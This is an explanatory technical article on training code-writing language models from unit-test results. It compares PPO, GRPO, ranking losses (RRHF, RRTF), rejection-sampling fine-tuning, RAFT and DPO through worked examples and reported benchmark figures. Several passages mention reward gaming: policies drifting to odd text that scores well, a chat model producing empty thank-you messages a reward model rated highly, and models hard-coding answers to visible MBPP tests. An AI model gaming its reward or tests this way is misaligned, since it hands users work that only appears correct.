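# Training code models by ranking and selecting test-scored candidates instead of PPO

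## How code models are trained against tests

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions of what they should do. After its initial training, developers can improve it by having it write several programs for each problem, running those programs against tests, and adjusting the model so that programs like the successful ones become more probable. Early systems, in 2022 and 2023, relied on reinforcement learning, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) became the usual point of comparison. From 2023 on, other groups tried the simpler approach of ranking the tested programs, or keeping only those that pass, and training on the result much as they would on ordinary examples. Whether this approach can replace PPO depends partly on how PPO uses test results and partly on which of PPO's drawbacks the simpler methods remove.

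### Programs, tests and pass rates

A language model writes a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and the text so far. The probability of the whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over programs for each problem. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution a policy. A program sampled for a problem is called a candidate.

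Developers usually train a policy by supervised fine-tuning. They collect problems $D$ with reference solutions $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and minimise $-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, D)$, which raises the probability of each reference token given the correct tokens before it. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *CodeRL* that the model only continues correct text during training but has to continue its own text in use, so its mistakes accumulate. The loss also rewards resemblance to one reference solution, although many different programs solve the same problem and a close copy can still fail, since a single stray space can break a Python program.

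Unit tests check a program's behaviour by running it on given inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. A candidate program can fail to compile, hit a runtime error, fail at least one test, or pass them all. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared tests with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap borrowed from machine translation, on programs from OpenAI's early code model Codex, and found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

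Results in this field usually come as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing exactly k programs gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of k would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

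If 3 of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, which is too low. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses pass@1 as its primary measure. Codex solved 28.8% of its benchmark problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. This gap makes training on tested samples attractive, because the model can already write many of the correct programs but does so too rarely.

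Four benchmarks recur in the evidence:

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems"), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short Python problems with three tests each. The prompt normally shows the tests, so a model can occasionally hard-code the answers.
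- APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites at three levels of difficulty, half of them for training, with about 21 tests each.
- CodeContests is a collection of programming-contest problems that DeepMind released in 2022 with its AlphaCode system.

### A narrow sense of "alignment"

Many papers describe training on test results as "alignment", a term used in more than one sense. Chen and colleagues used it broadly, calling a system misaligned if it is capable of doing what the user wants but does something else. Their example was a model that, when the user's code contains subtle mistakes, continues with code that looks good but is wrong, because such code resembles its training data. In most of the later training literature, including *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), aligning a model means making its outputs agree with a feedback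 signal, here the test results. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote explicitly in *PanGu-Coder2* that they sought correctness "instead of aligning the model with human intents".

Test results cover only part of what a user wants. In *RLPF* (2026), a model trained on correctness alone solved 50.0% of a set of performance-sensitive tasks, but it produced a program that was both correct and faster than the baseline on only 31.7%. More than a third of its correct programs were therefore no faster than the baseline.

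### PPO step by step

PPO repeats a cycle that begins by sampling answers to a batch of problems from the current policy and scoring them. In the standard setup for chat models, the scores come from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to predict how good an answer is. For code, the scores can instead come from a rule that turns test outcomes into numbers.

The score arrives only once the answer is complete, and PPO has to adjust the probability of every token in it. So the last token receives the score, and every token receives a small penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model:

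$$r_t = \text{score (last token only)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. The log-ratio averaged over samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, a policy can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

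A raw score is hard to interpret. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a reward of 10, which could be good or bad depending on what one had reason to expect. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward from any partial answer. Writing $V(s_t)$ for its prediction before token $t$, the surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

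where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The advantage of a token, $A_t$, adds up the surprises from that token onwards, with smaller weights on the later ones. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 after a function's header and 0.8 after the line that picks the right algorithm. That line earns a surprise of about 0.5, long before any test has run. A good critic can in this way credit the part of a program that made the difference.

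Then comes the update. For each token, PPO compares the new policy with the one that drew the sample through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a good token's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive for a larger move. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the objective pessimistic, so if an update has lowered a good token's probability, the full gradient to raise it again remains. Clipping limits how far the model moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the starting model over the whole run. Finally, the critic learns from the rewards received, and the cycle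 repeats with new samples.

The standard setup thus uses at least four networks, as *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them: the policy and the critic, which are trained, and the reward model and the reference model, which stay frozen. The critic predicts the outcome from an unfinished answer, whereas the reward model scores finished answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic is often a small extra output layer on the policy, called a value head, so the four networks are not always four full-size models.

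### GRPO: the same loop without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the critic. The paper gives two reasons. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it must be accurate at every token even though usually only the last token receives a score.

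GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with a comparison among siblings. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same question, these receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight programs pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage, so the line that picks the algorithm is weighted no more heavily than the import statements. GRPO also shifts some of the computation to sampling, since it often uses far more samples per problem than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement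 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per problem.

The original version of GRPO put the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of the reward. Some later versions, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave the penalty out.

### Two separate savings

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic but still scored its samples with a learned reward model. Later users of GRPO often have no reward model either. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Dropping the critic and dropping the reward model are independent changes, but writers on code models often conflate them.

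Developers who score code with tests don't need a reward model, whichever training algorithm they use. If they rank or select candidates instead of using PPO, they don't need a critic either. In the simplest form of these methods, they also avoid the online loop by sampling once, running the tests once, and then training on a fixed dataset.

| Method | Reward model | Critic | Reference model | Fresh samples during training |
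|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PPO, tests | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO, tests | no | no | usually | yes |
| Ranking or selection, tests | no | no | in some methods | optional |

Shen and colleagues adapted their ranking method from one for human preferences, which they recommended because tuning with it needs only one or two models, fewer than reinforcement learning from human feedback. That comparison is fair for chat models, but the reinforcement-learning systems for code that they hoped to improve on had no learned reward model, so much of the reduction had already happened.

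### CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF

CodeRL, from Le and colleagues at Salesforce, gave a program a reward of +1 if it passed all tests, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1 for a compile error. Its successors copied this rule. CodeRL trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, using REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO that multiplies the gradient of a sample's log-probability by its reward.

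Almost every sample from such a weak model fails, so raw rewards would make them all less likely. To avoid this, Le and colleagues subtracted the reward of the program that the model writes when it always takes the most probable token. If that program crashes (−0.6) and a sample runs but fails a test (−0.3), the sample counts as +0.3 and becomes more likely. Removing this baseline hurt results more than any other change they made to how they estimated rewards. CodeRL also had a critic, though an unusual one, a smaller network that learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. Its token-by-token predictions weighted the update.

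Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained PPOCoder with PPO proper in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They kept CodeRL's scoring rule but added points for structural similarity to a reference solution, because test results alone gave too sparse a signal. They also replaced CodeRL's supervised loss, which had kept the model near its starting point, with a KL penalty. On APPS, PPOCoder's pass@1 was almost the same as CodeRL's, at 1.74% against 1.71%. On MBPP, which neither model had trained on, they reported a pass@80 of 68.2% against 63.0% and credited both PPO and the KL penalty. That advantage looks fragile, because *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later reported 68.1% for CodeRL on the same measure.

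RLTF, by Liu and colleagues at Tencent, kept generating new samples with the latest version of the model, whereas CodeRL had learned from samples collected beforehand. RLTF also gave finer feedback. When an error message named a line, it penalized only that line, and a program that failed some tests received a reward of −0.3 plus 1.3 times the fraction it passed. With the same 770-million-parameter model on APPS, supervised training alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30%. Reinforcement learning on previously collected samples with coarse feedback gave 1.29%. Fresh samples alone raised this to 1.37%, finer feedback alone to 1.34%, and both together to 1.45%.

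### What their critics objected to

In July 2023, Shen and colleagues argued that using test results directly as rewards had improved the base models only a little. They also argued that PPO was complicated to implement and hard to train on large models, and that running tests during training took too much time. As a result, they wrote, earlier groups had experimented only on models of modest size. They applied their own ranking method to a model with 15 billion parameters.

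The two sides contradict each other on speed. Liu and colleagues held that test feedback adds no notable delay, and gave this as a reason to train online. Yet their setup needed three machines to generate samples alongside one that trained, and a candidate that crashed with a segmentation fault could hang the whole run until they moved every test into a separate process. Sampling may well take more time than testing. Ranking methods must sample too, though they can do it once, in advance.

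Miao and colleagues later added that CodeRL's rule is too coarse because it gives the same −1 to a program with one syntax error as to a program with many. This is a valid criticism of the rule, but not of PPO. Liu and colleagues had already refined the rule while still using reinforcement learning.

The objection about model size became outdated fastest. The largest model in the RLTF experiments had 2.7 billion parameters, and its score rose from 1.64% to 2.04%, a bigger gain than the smaller model's. In *RLEF* (2024), reinforcement learning on test results, with a critic, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on held-out contest problems from 10.2% to 16.0%, with three attempts per problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

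## How ranking and selection turn test results into a training signal

Ranking and selection methods differ in how they use a set of tested candidates. RRHF and RRTF, its adaptation to code, train the policy to assign higher probabilities to candidates with higher test scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the policy only on the programs that pass. DPO pairs a passing program with a failing one and trains the policy to increase the probability of the passing program relative to the failing one.

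A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose a policy has written four programs for one problem, each 50 tokens long.

| Candidate | Test outcome | Score | $p$ | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all tests pass | 3 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| B | some tests pass | 2 | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | runtime error | 1 | −0.7 | 0.50 |
| D | compile error | 0 | −1.4 | 0.25 |

Here $p$ is the program's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, and the last column is $e^p$. B and C both fail, yet the policy gives each a higher probability than A.

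### RRHF

The ranking loss in RRHF comes from work on text summarisation. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) had a standard summarisation model write several summaries of each article and compared the best with the worst. The model gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, so *BRIO* added a loss that penalises the model for giving a worse summary a higher probability than a better one. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied a simplified version of this loss to chat models in place of PPO, and reported results about as good as PPO's on a dialogue dataset.

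RRHF collects $k$ answers to a prompt $x$. They can come from the policy itself, from other models or from people, and in the standard version they all exist before training begins. Each answer $y_i$ has a reward $r_i$, which for chat comes from a reward model or human raters and for code can come from tests. The policy $\pi$ then scores every answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

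The ranking loss runs over all pairs in which answer $i$ has a lower reward than answer $j$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

A pair adds to the loss only if the worse answer has the higher $p$. The second part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the answer with the highest reward, $y_{\text{best}}$, and the total is the plain sum of the two:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t}), \qquad L = L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{ft}}$$

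The four candidates form six pairs, and the policy has two of them in the wrong order. $p_B$ exceeds $p_A$ by 0.3 and $p_C$ exceeds $p_A$ by 0.2, so the ranking loss is 0.5. A gradient step raises $p_A$ with weight 2, one for each misordered pair, and lowers $p_B$ and $p_C$ with weight 1 each. D is already correctly ranked last, so $p_D$ receives no gradient.

The ranking loss is zero once the candidates are in the right order, however small the gaps between their probabilities. In the example, this would happen if $p_A$ rose to just above −0.6 and nothing else changed. BRIO's loss also required a margin of $\lambda$ for every place between two candidates in the ranking. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the example's loss would be 1.3 instead of 0.5, partly because the pairs A and D, and B and C, would add to it despite already being in the right order. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because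 RRHF worked well without it and tuning $\lambda$ took time. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) classes RRHF as a zero-margin contrastive loss, next to SLiC, a related method that kept a fixed margin. The sum includes only pairs with unequal rewards, so if all four programs crashed with a runtime error, the ranking loss would be zero whatever their probabilities.

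Without the division by length in $p_i$, a long correct program would usually rank below a short wrong one, because every extra token lowers a program's total log-probability. *SimPO* (2024), a later preference method, uses the same average, and in its experiments removing the division hurt results more than any other change to the method. The version without it still ranked pairs wrongly when the better answer was shorter, and it drifted towards longer answers.

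However, averaging can give a higher score to a program that the policy is less likely to sample. A 100-token program at −0.5 per token has a higher $p$ than a 20-token program at −0.9, but its total log-probability is −50 against −18, so the policy is far more likely to sample the short one. If the long program is the correct one, the pair already satisfies the ranking loss even though the policy keeps producing the wrong program.

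RRHF also uses no reference model or KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue that it needs neither because its samples are fixed in advance, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing. Their experiments suggest that the fixed samples, not the ranking loss, remove the need for them. When they refreshed the samples every 32 steps, the average reward rose from about −1 to 0.34, but the model was producing friendly, empty thank-you messages that the reward model scored highly. Adding a KL penalty restored sensible text, with a reward of −0.86, but required a reference model again.

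### RRTF: ranking for code

Shen and colleagues replaced the human feedback in RRHF with tests and a teacher, which is either a stronger model or a human expert. The policy is called the student. They used this three-step procedure to train PanGu-Coder2, which solved 62.2% of the problems in HumanEval.

1. Sample programs for each problem from both the student and the teachers, at various temperatures. This happens offline and in parallel. The problems came from a public set of about 20,000 coding instructions, which a language model rewrote repeatedly into harder ones. After cleaning, 68,000 problems remained.
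2. Run the programs and score them by the same four outcomes that Le and colleagues used in CodeRL, with a compile error lowest and a full pass highest. Drop every problem on which the teacher scored lower than the student. If the two land on the same outcome, rank the teacher's program higher.
3. Train on one teacher program and one student program per problem, with the loss

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_{\text{tea}} > r_{\text{stu}}} (r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{stu}})\,\max(0,\; p_{\text{stu}} - p_{\text{tea}})$$

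plus the fine-tuning loss on the teacher's program. (The original writes the same quantity with a minimum and a minus sign.)

The new factor in front makes an inversion add more to the loss when the outcomes are further apart. The published loss compares only two programs, but this example extends it to all four candidates for illustration. A and B differ by one point and A and C by two, which gives 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The crash now contributes more than the partial pass, although the policy's error in probability is smaller for the crash.

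With gap weights, the scores' values matter as well as their order. Shen and colleagues assign scores "from low to high" but don't state the values. If the scores were CodeRL's +1, −0.3, −0.6 and −1, the total would be almost the same, 0.71, but the partial pass would contribute slightly more than the crash. The tie rule also depends on the values. If two programs with the same outcome had the same score, their gap weight would be zero, and preferring the teacher's program would have no effect on the ranking loss. The rule therefore has an effect only if the teacher's program gets a small bonus.

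Because of the filter and the fine-tuning term, RRTF never uses the student's own successes as fine-tuning targets. If the teacher wrote B and the student wrote A, the student has solved the problem and the teacher has not, but RRTF discards the problem. If both programs pass, the fine-tuning term still trains the student to imitate the teacher's. RRTF is therefore partly a way of copying a stronger model, and PanGu-Coder2's score alone is not enough to tell how much the ranking contributed. The procedure also does not require the teacher's program to pass. When both programs fail in the same way, the fine-tuning term as published trains the student to imitate a failing program.

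### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RAFT

Selection is simpler still. Sample $k$ programs per problem, keep the set $S$ of those that pass, and minimise the ordinary fine-tuning loss on them:

$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

In the example, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on A alone. It ignores B, C and D, even though B and C were more probable than A. Their probability can fall only indirectly, as A's share of the total probability grows.

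In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied selection to school mathematics. They fine-tuned a model on human solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training question, and removed those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the human solutions and the selected ones together.

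Removing duplicates showed that accuracy gains depend on the number of distinct correct solutions, and that a better model can produce fewer of them. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model produced 53 correct solutions per question, only about five of them distinct, and its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions, fewer than three of them distinct, and its accuracy did not improve. Keeping all the duplicates gave similar accuracy but took more training time. Programs have no equation lists to compare, so a developer applying this to code has to choose another way to identify duplicates.

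Other groups use the same name for somewhat different procedures. *DeepSeekMath* continues training the fine-tuned model instead of going back to the pre-trained one. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) takes its samples from a teacher model such as GPT-4 rather than from the policy being trained. Miao and colleagues used the policy's own samples, with one passing program per problem.

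*RAFT* ("reward ranked fine-tuning"; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a loop. At each stage, the current policy generates $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch, a reward function scores them, and the policy is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The next stage draws fresh samples from the fine-tuned policy. Returning the best of $K$ answers is a well-known way to improve a model's output at inference time, but it takes $K$ times the compute. RAFT trains the policy to produce such an answer on the first attempt.

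Yuan and colleagues noticed the same tendency in RRHF. In one run, the trained model's average reward was −1.02, while the best training sample for each prompt averaged −0.95. In practice, the quality of the candidates limits how well the model can perform after one round of training.

RAFT uses rewards only to pick the winning candidate, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing. The original method takes the best of $K$ candidates even when the best is poor. With pass/fail rewards, developers usually keep only candidates that pass, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes RAFT this way. The paper also defines RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

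"Rejection sampling" also has an older, related meaning in statistics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues accept a sample with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. With $\beta = 0.5$, A is always accepted, B has a chance of about 14% and C about 2%. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, only the top-scoring program is accepted, which is the selection rule of RFT and RAFT. A larger $\beta$ keeps the accepted programs closer to what the model already writes. For code, a very small $\beta$ makes sense if the tests are trustworthy.

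### DPO on a passing and a failing program

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived their loss from the objective PPO pursues for chat models, which is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a given reward function $r$, that objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

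The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that they add up to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the equation also works in the other direction and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

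Next comes a model of preferences. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two rewards enters, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no reward model to train:

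$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO gradient raises the log-probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$ with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+))$, where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference. The weight is large when $\hat r$ is higher for $y^-$ than for $y^+$, and it shrinks as the policy learns to reverse that order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

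To use this for code, Miao and colleagues collected problems with tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces and had the model write eight programs for each problem. They labeled a program chosen if it passed every test and rejected otherwise. They then drew one chosen and one rejected program at random per problem, which yielded about 3,000 pairs. In the example, the chosen program would have to be A, and the rejected one could be B, C or D.

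Suppose A and B have total log-probabilities of −45 and −30, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. DPO measures only movement away from the reference, so B's large initial lead does not affect the loss. If training then adds 5 to A's log-probability and takes 5 from B's, the loss falls to 0.31 and the weight on the pair roughly halves. The pair is now in the right order by DPO's measure, but A's log-probability is −40 and B's is −35, so the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write B. RRHF's loss would still penalize this error. However, DPO's loss never reaches zero, so it keeps updating the policy, ever more weakly, after RRHF has stopped.

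Miao and colleagues give a further reason for preferring DPO. After training, its implicit reward $\hat r$ can distinguish two wrong programs that a rule would score equally, and they take this as a finer judgement of quality. In one of their two examples, the program with the higher $\hat r$ does look closer to a correct solution. In the other, the two programs return the same value for every input but their $\hat r$ values still differ by 0.74, so the finer distinctions need not reflect correctness.

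### The same candidates under GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* offers a convenient way to line these methods up. In each case the update is a sum over samples of a coefficient times the gradient of the sample's log-probability. A positive coefficient makes the program more likely and a negative one less likely. For the four candidates, the coefficients at the first update are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
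| RRHF, ranking term | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ranking term with RRTF's gap weights | +3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| RFT | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO on A and B, $\beta = 0.1$ | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Only the proportions within a row mean anything, because the methods differ in how they handle length and in their learning rates. The fine-tuning term in RRHF gives A a further push. (Software that divides by the sample standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5 for GRPO.)

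GRPO pushes D down as hard as B, although D is already improbable. RRHF instead pushes down the failures that the model considers more probable than the working program. The difference is smaller than it looks because GRPO draws new samples throughout training, so a policy that tends to write B will keep sampling it, and the pushes against it add up. A method with a fixed set of candidates lacks that correction, so it must either use the probabilities directly, as RRHF and DPO do, or ignore the failures, as RFT does.

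### Why ranking needs a fine-tuning term

A loss that depends only on differences can reach zero even as the working program becomes less likely. If $p_A$ falls from −0.9 to −1.2 while B and C fall to −1.3 and D stays at −1.4, RRHF's ranking loss is zero. But if the working program, A, is 50 tokens long, it has become about three million times less likely, and the probability has moved to programs outside the set, which the loss does not measure.

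In the BRIO paper, Liu and colleagues report that a summarisation model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them. The fine-tuning loss prevents this by keeping the probability of each token high in at least one good answer.

It is less clear how to weight the two losses. BRIO did best with the ranking loss multiplied by 100, whereas RRHF got worse with factors of 10 and 100. The published formulas also put the losses on different scales, since $L_{\text{rank}}$ uses averages over tokens and $L_{\text{ft}}$ uses a sum. In the example, the fine-tuning loss is 45 and the ranking loss is 0.5. An implementation that also averaged the fine-tuning loss would reduce it to 0.9.

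The ranking loss still seems to help. Yuan and colleagues started from a chat model with an average reward of −1.18. Training with the fine-tuning loss alone raised it to −1.14, and adding the ranking loss raised it to −1.03. Three repeated runs of a similar setup ranged from −1.01 to −1.05, so the difference is probably real, at least as this one reward model measures it.

DPO has no fine-tuning term to directly raise the preferred answer's probability. Its reference model doesn't do this either, because it also enters the loss only through a difference between the preferred and rejected answers. In principle, a passing program should still gain probability. According to a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies,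 and a passing program paired only with failing ones always wins. In practice, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often fall together. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports this drop on both training pairs and held-out data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely. This happens because, when the model's internal representations of two answers are similar, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The lost probability shifts to whatever lies in the direction that separates the two representations.

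This danger is plausible but uncertain for code. A passing and a failing program from the same policy may differ by a single comparison sign, but Razin and colleagues found that similar wording did not identify the harmful pairs in their chat data, while a measure built on the model's internal representations did. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss reduced the damage, but removing the pairs most similar by that measure worked better.

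### What partial passes add

With pass/fail scores, problems on which every candidate fails contribute nothing to training in RFT or DPO, as in GRPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explicitly filters out every group whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect. A graded score makes some problems usable even when no candidate fully solves them. *MA-RLHF* (2024) uses RLTF's graded reward, on the grounds that a program that passes some of the tests should also receive a positive signal.

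Whether that signal helps depends on how the method uses it. Without A in the example, B, C and D are already in the right order, so RRHF's ranking loss is zero. Only the fine-tuning term remains, and it trains the model to imitate B, a program that fails. A developer can avoid this by applying the fine-tuning term only to programs that pass every test, so that partial passes affect only the ranking.

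GRPO has a similar difficulty. With CodeRL's four reward values, B has an advantage of −0.10 when A is in the group and +1.16 when A is not, so GRPO slightly discourages the same wrong program in one case and strongly encourages it in the other. Encouraging it may help a weak policy, since a program that runs and passes some tests can be a step towards one that passes them all. A stronger policy risks learning to write programs that pass only some of the tests.

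The order of the outcomes is itself a convention. A program with the right algorithm and one index out of range is one edit away from correct, but it ends in a runtime error. The four-level score therefore ranks it below a program that misreads the problem but runs to the end, and may pass a test or two by luck.

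## What theory predicts about matching PPO

With a pass/fail reward, one step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on fresh samples has the same expected effect as one step of the simplest policy-gradient method, and with a small KL penalty, selection and reinforcement learning have the same ideal policy. Any lasting advantage of PPO must therefore come from something else, which could be stale samples, problems on which no candidate passes, the failures that selection throws away, the weight each method gives to easy problems, or how well training carries over to new problems.

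### One step on fresh samples

Let $p$ be the policy's pass rate on a problem $x$, meaning the total probability of all programs that pass the tests. REINFORCE, the method CodeRL used, maximises the expected reward. If the reward $R$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected reward is $p$ itself. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

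RFT also computes the last expression. The developer samples programs from the policy, the failures drop out because their reward is 0, and fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the rest. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) makes essentially this argument to present fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers as an implicit form of reinforcement learning.

PPO's clipping, KL penalty and critic hardly matter for this first step. Clipping has no effect because the new and old policies are still identical, and the KL penalty has zero gradient at the reference model. The critic subtracts a prediction made before each token appears, so it doesn't change the average gradient, though an accurate critic makes the gradient less noisy.

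For the same reason, scoring failures −1 instead of 0 doubles the expected gradient but leaves its direction unchanged. Failures can still reduce noise, and they matter more once the developer takes several steps on one batch. Reusing them is risky, though, because training can lower the log-probability of a failing program without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing failures leaves an objective that is bounded above, which makes training stable. PPO keeps failures and relies on clipping to limit their effect.

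### How much each problem counts

RFT averages gradients over programs, and the way it averages determines how much each problem counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the consequences. If the developer pools the passing programs from all problems, each problem contributes $\nabla p$ and training raises the average pass rate. If the developer instead averages over the passing programs of each problem separately, every solved problem counts equally. With $M$ samples per problem, the expected contribution is then

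$$\frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}\,\nabla p,$$

which approaches $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$, as $M$ grows. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with many samples it roughly follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The table gives the factor by which each version multiplies $\nabla p$.

| Pass rate | RFT, pooled | RFT, per problem, $M=8$ | RFT, per problem, large $M$ | GRPO, large group |
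|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.7 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that drawing the same number of samples for every problem biases the kept samples towards easy problems. With eight samples per problem, a pass rate of 0.9 yields 7.2 passing programs on average, and a pass rate of 0.05 yields 0.4. They propose drawing more samples for problems with low pass rates.

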